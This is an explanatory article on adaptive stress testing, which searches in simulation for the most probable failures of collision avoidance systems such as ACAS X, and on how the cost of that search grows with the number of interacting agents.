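# Adaptive stress testing with many interacting agents

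## How adaptive stress testing searches for a failure

Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for failures of a safety-critical system in simulation. A search algorithm controls the simulator's random events, such as a pilot's turn, a pedestrian's step or an error in a sensor reading, and looks for the most probable sequence that ends in a failure. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015) and used it to test a prototype system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and gives them instructions for avoiding it. Engineers have since applied AST to cars, trucks and ships.

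AST treats the tested system as a black box. The tester does not know the system's internals, or cannot usefully reason about them, and can only supply inputs and watch what happens. Formal verification instead models the system mathematically and either proves that no failure can happen or produces an example of one. Because it has to consider every possible execution, it often cannot handle large systems, and for those a search in simulation is often the only practical option.

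*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks that such a search can do. Falsification looks for any sequence of events that makes the system fail. Failure probability estimation estimates how often the system fails in ordinary operation. Most-likely failure analysis, which is the task AST does, looks for the failing sequence with the highest probability.

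### The objective and the reward

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) sets out the method in full. A simulator advances in discrete time steps. It contains the system under test, whose failures the tester wants to find, and its environment. At each step the system observes the environment and takes an action. The environment then changes, partly because of that action and partly because of a disturbance, which is any random influence that the search can set, such as wind or another driver's behaviour.

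Write s_t for the state of the whole simulator at step t, system and environment together, and x_t for the disturbance at that step. The disturbance model p(x | s) gives the probability of each disturbance in ordinary operation. Testers build it from expert knowledge or from data. The failure set F contains every state that counts as a failure, for example every state in which a car touches a pedestrian. The search algorithm plays the adversary: it picks x_0, x_1 and so on in order to bring the simulator into F. For a run that ends at step T, the objective is to

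maximise p(x_0 | s_0) × p(x_1 | s_1) × … × p(x_(T−1) | s_(T−1)), subject to s_T being in F.

The probability matters because an unconstrained adversary can nearly always cause a crash. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment. No driving software could avoid that collision, so an engineer learns very little from it.

To find the best sequence, AST uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries out choices, receives a numerical reward for each and shifts towards choices that earn more. The reward has three parts:

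- a constant bonus R_E, zero or larger, if the run ends in a failure;
- minus the miss distance d, if the run ends without one;
- log p(x_t | s_t) at every step before the end.

The logarithms turn the product in the objective into a sum, which is what reinforcement learning maximises. Because a larger number has a larger logarithm, the failing sequence with the largest sum of logs also has the largest product. The miss distance, such as the smallest gap between two aircraft, measures how close a run without a failure came to one. Without it, the reward would not distinguish near misses from other harmless runs, so it could not guide the search towards a failure. A large fixed penalty can replace the miss distance, but the search then usually takes longer. The reward does not depend on how severe a failure is, so once the search has found one, it looks only for a more probable one.

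In an invented example, a pedestrian crosses in front of an automated car during a run of three one-second steps. In each step the pedestrian walks on with probability 0.90, pauses with probability 0.08 or darts forward with probability 0.02, so there are 27 possible sequences. Suppose three of them end in a collision. The table shows these three and the most likely sequence, with natural logarithms.

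| Pedestrian's steps | Outcome | Probability | Sum of logs | Total reward if R_E = 0 | Total reward if R_E = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk, walk, walk | car stops 4 m away | 0.729 | −0.32 | −4.32 | −4.32 |
| pause, pause, walk | collision | 0.00576 | −5.16 | −5.16 | 94.84 |
| pause, walk, dart | collision | 0.00144 | −6.54 | −6.54 | 93.46 |
| dart, dart, dart | collision | 0.000008 | −11.74 | −11.74 | 88.26 |

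Falsification would accept any of the three collisions and might well stop at the triple dart, which no braking can prevent. AST favors "pause, pause, walk", which is 720 times as probable. This sequence also points to a fault that an engineer can repair. The car's software presumably treats a pedestrian who has stood still for two seconds as waiting, so the car speeds up again.

The bonus has to be large enough, though. With R_E = 0 and a miss distance of 4, the harmless crossing scores −4.32, which is higher than any collision in the table. A bonus of 100 puts all three collisions far ahead of it and leaves their order unchanged. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gets the same effect by giving a failure a reward of zero and a run that ends without one a very large penalty. In its crosswalk example, the penalty is 100,000 plus 10,000 times the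 final distance between car and pedestrian.

Koren and colleagues give two uses for the most probable failure. It shows one way the system can fail, and its probability is an upper bound on that of every other failing sequence. The bound applies only to individual sequences, so a thousand different failures, each slightly less probable than the top one, could together make the system far more dangerous than the top one suggests. In most real simulators the disturbances are continuous, so p is a probability density. The product of these densities can rank sequences, but it isn't the probability that one of them will occur.

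The result also depends on the disturbance model, and Koren and colleagues list the need for accurate models of all actors as one of the method's limits. Suppose real pedestrians pause with probability 0.01 and walk on with probability 0.97. Then the probability of "pause, pause, walk" falls to about 0.0001, while that of "pause, walk, dart" is about 0.0002, so the search would return a different collision as the most probable one.

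### Monte Carlo tree search

A computer can check 27 sequences one by one, but the same three choices over 50 steps give about 7 × 10^23 sequences for a single pedestrian, and further agents multiply the choices at every step. Lee and colleagues therefore use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of choices through repeated simulation. The root is the start of the scene, each branch is a disturbance that the search has tried, and each node is the situation that results from a series of disturbances. Each iteration simulates one run from the initial state to the end and has four stages.

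The first stage is selection. Starting at the root, the search follows existing branches downwards. At each node it takes the branch with the highest value of

Q(s, x) + c √( ln N(s) / N(s, x) ).

Here Q(s, x) is the average total reward, from that point onwards, of earlier runs through the branch. N(s) is the number of visits to the node, N(s, x) is the number of visits to the branch, and c is a constant that the tester sets. The square-root term in this formula, which is known as the upper confidence rule, gives rarely visited branches a bonus that shrinks as their visits increase.

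For example, a node might have 100 visits, with 60 to a branch whose average reward is −4 and 5 to a branch whose average is −6. With c = 1, these branches score about −3.7 and −5.0, so the search chooses the first one again. Raising c to 5 changes the scores to about −2.6 and −1.2, and the search chooses the less-visited branch instead. A suitable c depends on the scale of the rewards; Lee and colleagues used 100.

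When selection reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree, the expansion stage adds a node for it. The rollout stage then runs the simulator from the new node to the end, drawing disturbances at random from the disturbance model, as in ordinary operation. Finally, the update stage adds the run's total reward to the average of every branch on the path. Suppose four runs through a branch have averaged −6, and the fifth ends in a collision and receives a reward of 94. The new average is −6 + (94 + 6)/5 = 14, so the next iterations will favour that branch heavily.

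The tree stores averages, but the tester wants the single best run. A branch with one high-scoring failure among many harmless continuations can have a mediocre average. The best run may also come from a rollout, whose steps the tree does not record. The algorithm of Lee and colleagues therefore stores the highest-scoring run it has seen separately and returns it at the end.

Continuous disturbances cause a further difficulty. If a pedestrian's acceleration can take any value, each random draw is new. A search that kept drawing would give every branch one visit and would learn nothing about any of them. Progressive widening prevents this. A node may gain a new branch only while its number of branches is below

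k N^α,

where N is again the number of visits to the node, and k and α are constants. Otherwise the search has to choose among the branches that already exist.

Lee and colleagues set k to 0.5 and α to 0.85. A node then gets its first branch on its first visit, its second on the third visit and its third on the sixth. After 100 visits it has 26 branches. Their searches with two aircraft ran for 2,000 iterations, which gives the root about 320 branches, so the search tries each opening disturbance around six times on average. With α = 0.5 the root would have only 23 branches, and the search would try each of them far more often. A lower α therefore shifts the search's effort from trying new disturbances to learning more about old ones.

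MCTS with progressive widening is guaranteed to converge on the optimal solution only as the number of iterations approaches infinity, which no test can reach. A comparison with plain Monte Carlo simulation, which draws all disturbances from the disturbance model without steering the search toward failures, is more useful in practice. Lee and colleagues gave both methods equal computing time on the same 100 aircraft encounters. MCTS found more near-collisions as the time increased, while plain Monte Carlo found none.

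### Driving a black-box simulator with random seeds

The search described so far sets disturbances directly and reads the simulator's current state. Many simulators allow neither. For example, the collision avoidance software that Lee and colleagues tested was a compiled program that kept a hidden internal state between calls.

They get around this by using the simulator's random number generator. The generator is deterministic. It computes a stream of random-looking numbers from a starting value, called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same stream. The adversary therefore picks a seed at each step instead of a disturbance. The simulator feeds the seed to its generator, draws the disturbance from p(x | s) internally and moves on one step. It then returns the probability of the disturbance it drew, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance. Besides this step function,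 the search needs only a function that resets the simulator to its initial state and another that checks whether the run is over.

The seeds also let the search work without access to the simulator's hidden state. If all randomness in the simulator comes from the seeds, the same seeds in the same order always lead to the same situation. To return to the situation after step 20, the search resets the simulator and replays the first 20 seeds, so a node in the tree is just a list of seeds. Once the search has found a failure, an engineer can replay the whole list and watch the failure again. Replay is unreliable if the simulator also takes randomness from elsewhere, such as the timing of parallel processes, because the same seeds can then lead to different situations.

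Seeds are convenient but have no meaningful order, so seed 1,001 may produce a hard left turn where seed 1,000 produced a gentle climb. The search therefore cannot make a promising disturbance slightly stronger and can only draw another seed. When a simulator exposes its random variables, controlling them directly avoids this problem. AdaStress, a software package available under NASA's open-source licence, supports both approaches. Its black-box interface sets a random seed, while its "gray-box" interface lets the search sample the random variables itself and pass the values to the simulator. With either interface, the user must supply a simulation with random variables of known distribution, a criterion for failure and preferably a measure of how close the simulation came to failure.

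In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network can replace the search tree. The network takes in either the current state or only the starting conditions and its own previous disturbances, then outputs the next disturbance. Training adjusts it towards higher total reward. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) tested a pedestrian crossing with 32 different starting conditions. Networks without access to the simulator's state found collisions in 30 cases, while tree search found them in 21.

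### Recent use, and what an empty search means

Much recent work uses neural networks of this kind. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, test a ship's collision avoidance system against several other ships that the adversary controls. An earlier version of their method, with one adversarial ship, had produced near-collisions but no collisions. The adversary sets waypoints for its ships, and each ship sails to its next waypoint before it gets another. They use waypoints because steering the ships from moment to moment tends to produce jerky courses that no crew would follow.

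In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied AST to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their scenario, another vehicle merges into the truck's lane, and the adversary adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. They based the disturbance model on the sensor's accuracy requirement rather than on measurements of a real sensor's errors. Plain Monte Carlo simulation produced no collision in 2,000 runs. After 1,000 training runs, the AST adversary caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 test runs.

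The collisions AST found were not the most probable ones available. Warner and colleagues tested the same truck with a second method, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the least safe runs and samples new runs from it. This method caused collisions in only 3.1% of runs, but the disturbances in its runs were vastly more probable, with an average log-probability of about −1,490, against −2,870 for AST. The AST collisions also all followed much the same pattern.

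The balance between the terms of the reward is probably part of the explanation. When Warner and colleagues raised the penalty for a run without a collision from 1,000 to 10,000 in their tuning experiments, the share of runs with a collision rose from 72% to 96%, but the average log-probability fell from about −2,120 to −5,360. A large bonus did no harm in the pedestrian example because the best sequence can be read off the table, whereas a learning algorithm has to find it. If nearly all of the reward comes from crashing, the algorithm may settle on an unlikely way to crash and never find the likelier ones. Koren and colleagues had warned that AST can get stuck in this way.

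The truck example also shows that a clean record can mean little. The planner completed 2,000 runs without a collision, but it collided when an adversary chose the errors. The 2,000 runs also leave considerable uncertainty about the crash rate, because a planner that crashed on average once in every 667 runs would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing them all without a crash.

An AST search that finds no failure does not prove that the system is safe either. Lee and colleagues point out that perhaps no failure was reachable from that starting position, or perhaps the algorithm missed one. Stanford AI Lab's overview of the field, *black box safety validation*, lists as an open problem how sure we can be that a system is safe when a search has found no failure. A statistical bound like the one above relies on independent random runs, so it does not apply to an adaptive search,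 where the adversary chooses each run based on the earlier ones.

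## Three aircraft with the ACAS X collision avoidance system

Lee and colleagues first tried AST on a prototype of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing to succeed TCAS, the system that airliners already carried. Their first paper, in 2015, included encounters with more than two aircraft, and the longer paper that followed describes these tests in detail. Every aircraft in the tests carried the same prototype, so several copies of the system had to work together.

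### Advisories and coordination messages

ACAS X tracks nearby aircraft and issues a resolution advisory when a collision may be 20 to 40 seconds away. The advisory is an instruction to fly at a certain vertical speed ("climb at 1,500 feet per minute") or to stay within a limit ("do not descend"). The version that Lee and colleagues tested never instructs pilots to turn.

TCAS chooses its advisories with hand-written rules, whereas ACAS X picks the advisory with the lowest expected cost from a table computed in advance. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) lists the table's inputs as the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. These inputs cover only one other aircraft, so when several are nearby, ACAS X looks up the costs for each one separately and then combines them.

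If two aircraft both carry a collision avoidance system, the systems must not send both aircraft up or both down. A system that issues a climb advisory therefore sends the other aircraft the message "do not climb", and one that issues a descend advisory sends "do not descend". Each aircraft has a unique identification number, its Mode S address. The aircraft with the lower number leads, and the other has to choose a compatible advisory. *Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar, 2013) describes one exception in TCAS. If the follower issues an advisory first, the leader's first advisory has to be compatible with it. The messages contain no positions or plans, and each concerns a single pair of aircraft.

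This works well for two aircraft. Asmar simulated 1.33 million encounters between two equipped aircraft and counted near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. With ACAS X but no coordination, the NMAC rate was 5.3% of the rate without a collision avoidance system. The best version of the message scheme reduced this to about 0.2%.

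### The searches with two and three aircraft

The simulator of Lee and colleagues advances one second at a time. The disturbances are each pilot's intended acceleration, climb or descent rate, and turn rate. One random seed per step sets these for all aircraft. The joint disturbance, meaning the disturbances of all aircraft in one step, therefore consists of six numbers with two aircraft and nine with three.

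Pilots always obey advisories, but they begin responding five seconds after the first one and three seconds after later ones. During the first delay, they continue flying as they intended. Once they respond, the advisory sets their vertical speed, while the search still controls their turns and changes in airspeed. The sensors have no errors.

| | Two aircraft | Three aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Starting positions | from a statistical model of US radar data | evenly spaced on a circle, all heading for its centre |
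| Maximum length | 50 steps | 50 steps |
| Iterations per search | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Searches that found an NMAC | 18 of 100 | 25 of 100 |

Lee and colleagues generate the initial conditions for the three aircraft with what they call the Star model. It draws each aircraft's speed, altitude and vertical speed at random from fixed ranges, and sizes the starting circle so that the aircraft would meet after about 40 seconds if nobody intervened.

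The last row does not show that a third aircraft raises the risk from 18% to 25%. In the Star model, all three aircraft head toward the same point, whereas the starting conditions for two aircraft follow patterns in real traffic. The three-aircraft searches also had half as many iterations, and more iterations might have found more NMACs. Even under identical conditions, a difference of seven in samples of 100 could easily be due to chance.

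Asmar's random simulations are better suited to that comparison because they run each set of encounters both with and without a collision avoidance system. In 1.39 million encounters between three equipped aircraft, the NMAC rate with ACAS X was 8.2% of the rate without it, compared with about 0.2% for two aircraft. The two sets of encounters also differ in other ways, but a gap this large suggests that a third aircraft makes collision avoidance much harder.

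The probability densities are even easier to misread than the find rates. Lee and colleagues give 5.3 × 10^−18 for one two-aircraft NMAC and 5.8 × 10^−7 for one three-aircraft NMAC. Each figure is a product of densities, and the two products have different numbers of factors, so the second NMAC is not necessarily 100 billion times as likely as the first.

A simplified simulator that draws one vertical speed per aircraft per second for 40 seconds makes 80 draws with two aircraft and 120 with three. Changing the unit from feet per minute to feet per second fits the same probability into a range of numbers one sixtieth as wide, so the density of every draw becomes 60 times as large. The product of the densities grows by a factor of 60^80 with two aircraft and 60^120 with three. The ratio between the two products therefore changes by a factor of 60^40, or about 10^71, although the flights are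 the same.

The densities also don't account for how likely the starting positions are. They measure only how ordinary the pilots' behaviour is once the encounter has begun, so a high density in a Star model encounter does not mean that the encounter is common.

### Three aircraft that all wait for the others

The main finding of the three-aircraft searches, which concerns the coordination messages, is that in some NMACs all three aircraft received the same "multithreat" advisory with the same climb rate. The pilots obeyed, and the aircraft closed in on each other horizontally without gaining any vertical separation. In the example Lee and colleagues show, the NMAC came after 38 seconds.

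Conflicting messages are not a fault in themselves. Suppose aircraft A is to pass above B, and B above C. B then receives "do not climb" from A and "do not descend" from C. B can obey both only by staying level, and ACAS X has an advisory for this, which in Asmar's design limits vertical speed to 250 feet per minute in either direction. B holds its altitude while A climbs and C descends, and the three aircraft move apart.

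The failure occurs when all three aircraft receive conflicting messages. If each pair has agreed on opposite directions, this can happen only when the agreements form a circle in which A is to pass above B, B above C, and C above A.

| Aircraft | Messages when A is above B and B above C | Messages in the circle |
|---|---|---|
| A | "do not descend" from B and C: climbs | "do not descend" from B, "do not climb" from C: stays level |
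| B | "do not climb" from A, "do not descend" from C: stays level | "do not climb" from A, "do not descend" from C: stays level |
| C | "do not climb" from A and B: descends | "do not descend" from A, "do not climb" from B: stays level |

B receives the same messages in both cases, so the messages don't show whether its neighbours are about to move away. Staying level is safe only if they do, so Asmar's design withholds the level-off advisory when an aircraft without a collision avoidance system is at nearly the same altitude and not moving away fast enough. When the other aircraft do have a system, the design assumes that one will climb and the other descend. In the circle, all three aircraft stay level because each system makes this assumption about the other two.

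Each of the three pairs can agree in two ways on which aircraft passes above the other, which gives eight combinations. Six put the aircraft in a consistent order and two form a circle. The eight are far from equally likely, because the aircraft's altitudes have an order at any one moment. A circle could arise if the pairs reach their agreements at different moments. The aircraft keep climbing or descending in between, partly because pilots take five seconds to respond, so a later agreement may no longer fit an earlier one.

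A test with two aircraft cannot reveal this failure, because each aircraft receives messages from only one other and a single pair cannot form a circle. Testing A with B, B with C and C with A one pair at a time would not reveal it either, since each pair would separate correctly and the fault appears only when all three agreements apply at once.

Lee and colleagues showed the result to the ACAS X developers and learned that it was a known issue with pairwise coordination. The developers of both TCAS and ACAS X were already working on it. AST had found the fault without any information about the messages.

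Lee and colleagues call the case very rare but important. It is probably more common in the Star model than in real traffic, because the model brings all three aircraft together at once. Asmar cites an analysis of nine months of traffic data that found 3,803 encounters with multiple threats, 95% of which involved three aircraft. Most such encounters begin with two aircraft, and others join later.

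### Too little room to manoeuvre

In another group of NMACs, one aircraft was trapped between two others. Lee and colleagues show an encounter in which aircraft 1 flies at the middle altitude from second 10 to second 36. It has to avoid one aircraft below it while another descends towards it from above, and an NMAC follows at 39 seconds. The encounter's density is 1.0 × 10^−16, far below that of the coordination failure. Both encounters involve three aircraft and last about equally long, so their densities are roughly comparable, and the lower density means that the pilots had to behave much more unusually to produce this NMAC.

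The way ACAS X combines costs may make such cases harder. For each advisory, it takes the highest cost against any intruder, then picks the advisory for which that cost is lowest. In Asmar's example, climbing has a cost of 11 against the first intruder and 0 against the second, while descending has costs of 7 and 8. The highest cost is 11 for climbing and 8 for descending, so the system advises a descent.

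With this rule, the system never alerts earlier than it would for a single intruder. If issuing no advisory has the lowest cost against each intruder separately, its worst cost across the intruders is also the lowest. But an aircraft that has to get above or below two others may need to start sooner than one that has to avoid only the nearer of them.

An earlier alert might not have saved aircraft 1. Lee and colleagues doubt that the encounter had a satisfactory solution, and AST cannot settle the question because it searches for probable failures whether or not they were avoidable. The developers can change a protocol that leaves three aircraft waiting for each other, but they may be unable to help an aircraft that has no room left to maneuver.

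Lee and colleagues looked for avoidable failures with a variant called differential adaptive stress testing. It drives two simulators with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and rewards an NMAC in the first and a wide separation in the second. They searched from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best runs from each. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 contained an NMAC with ACAS X but not with TCAS. When they reversed the roles of the two systems, 39 runs contained an NMAC with TCAS but not with ACAS X. The comparison is not exact, because the same seed can produce different pilot behaviour once the two simulations have diverged. All the encounters involved two aircraft, so they do not show whether TCAS would have done better than ACAS X with more aircraft.

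The three-aircraft searches also found failures seen in the two-aircraft tests. In some, two aircraft crossed in altitude after an advisory but before the pilots had responded, so the aircraft advised to climb began its climb from below the other. In others, a pilot manoeuvred against the advisory during the response delay, or suddenly climbed or dived. The third aircraft typically made these situations worse. Lee and colleagues do not report how many of the 25 NMACs were of each kind, so it is unclear how many needed a third aircraft.

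It is also unclear how many of the 25 NMACs took a directed search to find. Lee and colleagues compared tree search with plain Monte Carlo simulation only on two-aircraft encounters. The Star model starts all three aircraft on a collision course, so random pilot behaviour might also have produced some of the NMACs. The coordination failure is a plausible example because it required less unusual flying than the crowded encounter.

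### Coordination in the later standards

RTCA, the US body that writes the technical standards for such equipment, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. The system still coordinates aircraft in pairs. Katz and colleagues, whose review covers the current standard, DO-385A, describe the same leader and follower arrangement and the same method of combining costs from separate pairs. They mention no specific remedy for the three-way conflict, so it is unclear whether the developers removed it by other means, such as an extra rule for aircraft that all receive conflicting messages.

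The main obstacle to a different scheme is compatibility with TCAS, which ACAS X has to operate alongside for many years. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, part of the international rules for civil aviation, accepts ACAS X as an alternative that remains fully interoperable with TCAS. The European Union (2025) also allows large aircraft to carry either system. Katz and colleagues discuss global coordination, in which all aircraft share their sensor measurements and select the best joint action. This could prevent a circle of agreements, but it needs more communication and computation and has difficulty when the measurements are very uncertain.

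Two-aircraft encounters have also remained central to validation. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compares a revised ACAS X with TCAS in simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. It reports a safety benefit of 16% to 24% when pilots follow their advisories. This figure does not cover conflicts among three aircraft, because each simulated encounter involves only two. The report treats the risk in multi-aircraft encounters as a separate, second-priority criterion.

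## How the cost of the search grows with the number of agents

Tests with two aircraft are popular partly because they take little computation. Koren and colleagues write that testers usually compromise by limiting how many other actors a scene contains and what each of them may do. They warn that these limits can remove the complexity needed to produce a rare but important failure. For example, a test with only two aircraft could not have shown three copies of ACAS X all waiting for each other.

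How much the compromise saves depends on whether one measures the time to simulate a step, which grows moderately with the number of agents, or the number of possible choices, which grows exponentially.

### Joint choices and paths

Suppose each of N agents has D possible disturbances in every step. The joint disturbance then has D^N possible values, and there are D^(NT) possible paths over T steps. The pedestrian in the first section had three choices (walk, pause or dart) in each of three steps, which gives 3^3 = 27 paths.

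| Pedestrians | Joint choices per step | Paths over three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 27 |
| 2 | 9 | 729 |
| 5 | 243 | 14 million |
| 10 | 59,049 | 2 × 10^14 |
| 30 | 2 × 10^14 | 9 × 10^42 |

The exponent is the product of N and T, so ten pedestrians over three steps have as many paths as one pedestrian over 30 steps. Tree search works much better with the single pedestrian. Its tree is deep but has only three branches at each node, so the search can try all three many times and find the best one before focusing on later steps. With ten pedestrians, each node has 59,049 possible branches, and the search has no information about a branch until it has tried it.

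The growth in the number of possibilities does not directly affect the running time. Lee and colleagues calculate the time for a search as the number of iterations multiplied by the time for one run, which consists of a reset and a number of steps. A tester can therefore run 1,000 iterations with 30 aircraft almost as easily as with three, but those iterations cover a far smaller share of the possibilities.

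In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) say that testing a team of learned agents takes more computation than testing one because of this exponential growth. The agents share one reward, so their estimates of future reward should roughly agree. To reduce the number of simulations, the method runs a test only from starting positions where these estimates differ by more than a set threshold. This avoids wasted runs but does not reduce the number of possible paths. It also requires access to the agents' internal estimates, which a black-box tester does not have.

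Shrinking the set of choices requires treating the agents separately. For example, four cars with seven choices each have 2,401 joint choices but only 28 individual ones.

### The time to simulate one step

N agents form N(N−1)/2 pairs and N(N−1)(N−2)/6 triples, so 30 agents form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. A simulator that checks every pair for a collision does 435 checks per step with 30 agents, compared with one for two agents. With ACAS X, each aircraft also looks up costs separately for every other aircraft in range, so 30 aircraft all in range of each other would need 870 sets of look-ups per step.

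Simulators rarely compute anything for each group of three agents, but the number of such groups matters to a tester who hopes to use small scenes instead of the full one. Testing every group of three among 30 aircraft separately would take 4,060 searches and would still miss any failure that requires four or more aircraft.

Measured running time and memory use are often lower than expected from the number of agent pairs. *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture* (2026) describes a traffic simulation in which every car runs its own copy of a driver model. Running time and memory use grew roughly in proportion to the number of cars, and each car used about 7.5 megabytes. Running the driver models and passing data to them presumably took most of the time, so the growing number of pairs had little effect.

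Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, found a steeper rise when pedestrians moved at random. Five of them took 8.15 milliseconds of computing time, about eleven times the 0.72 milliseconds for one. For pedestrians who planned their movements ahead, the time rose only from 10.3 to 24.6 milliseconds.

If each agent has three choices, going from two agents to 30 multiplies the number of joint choices by about 2 × 10^13. The computation per step grows far less. Even if it were proportional to the number of pairs of agents, it would increase by a factor of 435, which a tester with enough computers can handle.

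### Log-probabilities that drown out the miss distance

Adding agents also changes the balance between the log-probability and miss-distance terms in the reward. If the agents' disturbances are independent, the log-probability of a joint disturbance is the sum of N separate logs, and a run of T steps adds up N × T of them. The miss distance doesn't grow with N, because it is always the gap between the car and the nearest pedestrian.

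With the probabilities from the pedestrian example (0.90, 0.08 and 0.02), one pedestrian's log-probability in one step averages −0.38, with a standard deviation of 0.83. Over 50 steps, the sum for one pedestrian averages about −19, with a standard deviation of 6. For 30 pedestrians, it averages about −563, with a standard deviation of 32. Two harmless runs can easily differ by 30 points just because some people far from the car paused more often in one of them. If the car passes a pedestrian at one metre in the first run and at ten metres in the second, the miss distance contributes a difference of only nine points, so the search will mostly learn to keep the bystanders walking.

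The tester can correct this by giving the miss distance a larger weight. The random spread of the sum grows with the square root of N, so with 30 pedestrians a weight of about 5.5 would restore the balance that holds with one. Dividing all the log-probabilities by 5.5 has much the same effect, and it keeps the failures in the same order because every run's sum is divided by the same number.

The bonus for a failure must cover the whole range between the most and least probable paths to guarantee that every collision scores higher than every harmless run. That range grows in proportion to N × T, faster than the random spread, from about 11 points for one pedestrian over three steps to about 5,700 for 30 pedestrians over 50 steps. A bonus that large may make the search settle on improbable crashes, as in the truck tests.

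Koren and colleagues choose such constants separately for each problem. Their penalty for a run without a failure is ten times as large in the crosswalk problem as in the one where a cart balances a pole, and they give no rule for adjusting it to the number of agents.

Crowded scenes also bias the search towards early failures. A collision ends the run, so no further log-probabilities count against it. Each step cut off avoids an average penalty of 0.4 points with one pedestrian and 11 points with 30. A strange collision in the second step may then score better than a more natural one in the tenth, because the bystanders' log-probabilities have added up over fewer steps.

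### What random seeds hide

The search that Lee and colleagues ran on ACAS X seems to avoid the exponential growth. It picks one random seed per step and would still pick only one with 30 aircraft. They used the same tree settings for two and three aircraft.

Each seed produces a single draw from the joint distribution of all disturbances. If a seed gives aircraft A the turn needed for a failure but gives aircraft B the wrong one, the search cannot keep A's turn and try again only for B, because a new seed changes both.

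Suppose a failure occurs only if each of N agents makes a particular disturbance in the same step, and each disturbance has a probability of 1/10. One draw produces this combination with probability 10^−N, so the search needs 10^N draws on average. Plain Monte Carlo sampling usually has this problem with rare events, and *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) gives it as the reason for sampling from a different distribution.

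Suppose the search can set each agent's disturbance separately and can detect when one agent's disturbance helps. It redraws the first agent's disturbance until it finds the right one, which takes ten tries on average, then keeps it and moves on to the second agent. Finding the whole combination for N agents takes about 10N draws.

Progressive widening further limits the number of joint draws. With k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, a root visited 1,000 times has only about 0.5 × 1,000^0.85 = 177 branches, so the search has tried about 177 joint disturbances for the first step. The last column of the table gives the chance that the right combination is among them.

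| Agents | Joint draws needed | Draws needed one agent at a time | Chance with 177 joint draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | almost certain |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 83% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 30 | 16% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 50 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 100 | 1 in 56 million |

The last column is too pessimistic if the combination works at any moment of the run. A search with 1,000 runs of 50 steps has up to 50,000 draws, about 280 times as many. Each additional agent makes the combination ten times as rare, so the extra draws offset only two or three additional agents.

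The three-aircraft searches used these settings and 1,000 iterations. Each joint disturbance contains nine numbers, which have 512 combinations even if each number is classed only as low or high, so 177 draws cannot cover them all. The two-aircraft searches tried about 320 opening disturbances and had only 64 such combinations to cover.

The estimate of 10N draws assumes that the miss distance, or some other measure, improves with each agent's contribution. Suppose instead that A's turn brings the aircraft closer together only if B also turns. A's turn alone then doesn't improve the measure, so the search has to find both turns together, which takes 100 draws. If the agents form groups of g whose disturbances only help in combination, the search needs about (N/g) × 10^g draws. Ten agents in five pairs need 500 draws, but ten agents who all depend on each other need 10 billion, and separate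 control doesn't help.

*Scalable Anytime Planning for Multi-Agent MDPs* (Choudhury, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses such small groups to plan for cooperating teams. An adversary's task of steering many agents towards one failure is mathematically the same as planning for a team with a common goal. The search uses a coordination graph, which connects two agents if the value of one's choice depends on the other's. It keeps an average reward for each agent's individual choices and for each pair of choices that two connected agents can make.

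For 30 agents with three choices each, this takes 90 individual averages and, if every agent is connected to every other, 3,915 averages for pairs. A tree over joint choices could need 2 × 10^14 averages at a single node, far more than a computer's memory can hold. Separate averages also make better use of each simulation, because one run updates an average for every agent and every connected pair. However, they are less accurate, because a sum of values for pairs cannot exactly represent a failure that needs three particular disturbances and shows no warning signs when only two of them occur.

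A similar search could use seeds if the simulator had a separate random number generator for each agent. The search could then keep A's seed and change B's.

### Any failure and the most probable failure

More agents can also make the search easier, at least when any failure counts, because each additional pedestrian is another person the car might hit. If each pedestrian leads to a failure with probability q and the pedestrians don't affect each other, the probability of at least one failure with N pedestrians is 1 − (1 − q)^N.

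In the three-step example, a single pedestrian has a collision in 0.72% of random runs. Suppose that 10 or 30 such pedestrians cross independently, and the car treats each of them as it would treat one alone. In the most probable collision, one pedestrian pauses twice and walks on while all the others keep walking. Any pedestrian can be the one who pauses, so this collision has as many equally probable versions as there are pedestrians. All of these versions are included in the table.

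| Pedestrians | Random runs needed for any collision | Random runs needed for a most probable collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 139 | 174 |
| 10 | 14 | about 300 |
| 30 | 5 | about 55,000 |

The two numbers are close for one pedestrian and differ by a factor of about 10,000 for 30. Each bystander has a 72.9% chance of walking on in all three steps, so all 29 very rarely do. With 30 pedestrians, a typical collision therefore includes about nine pauses or darts by bystanders.

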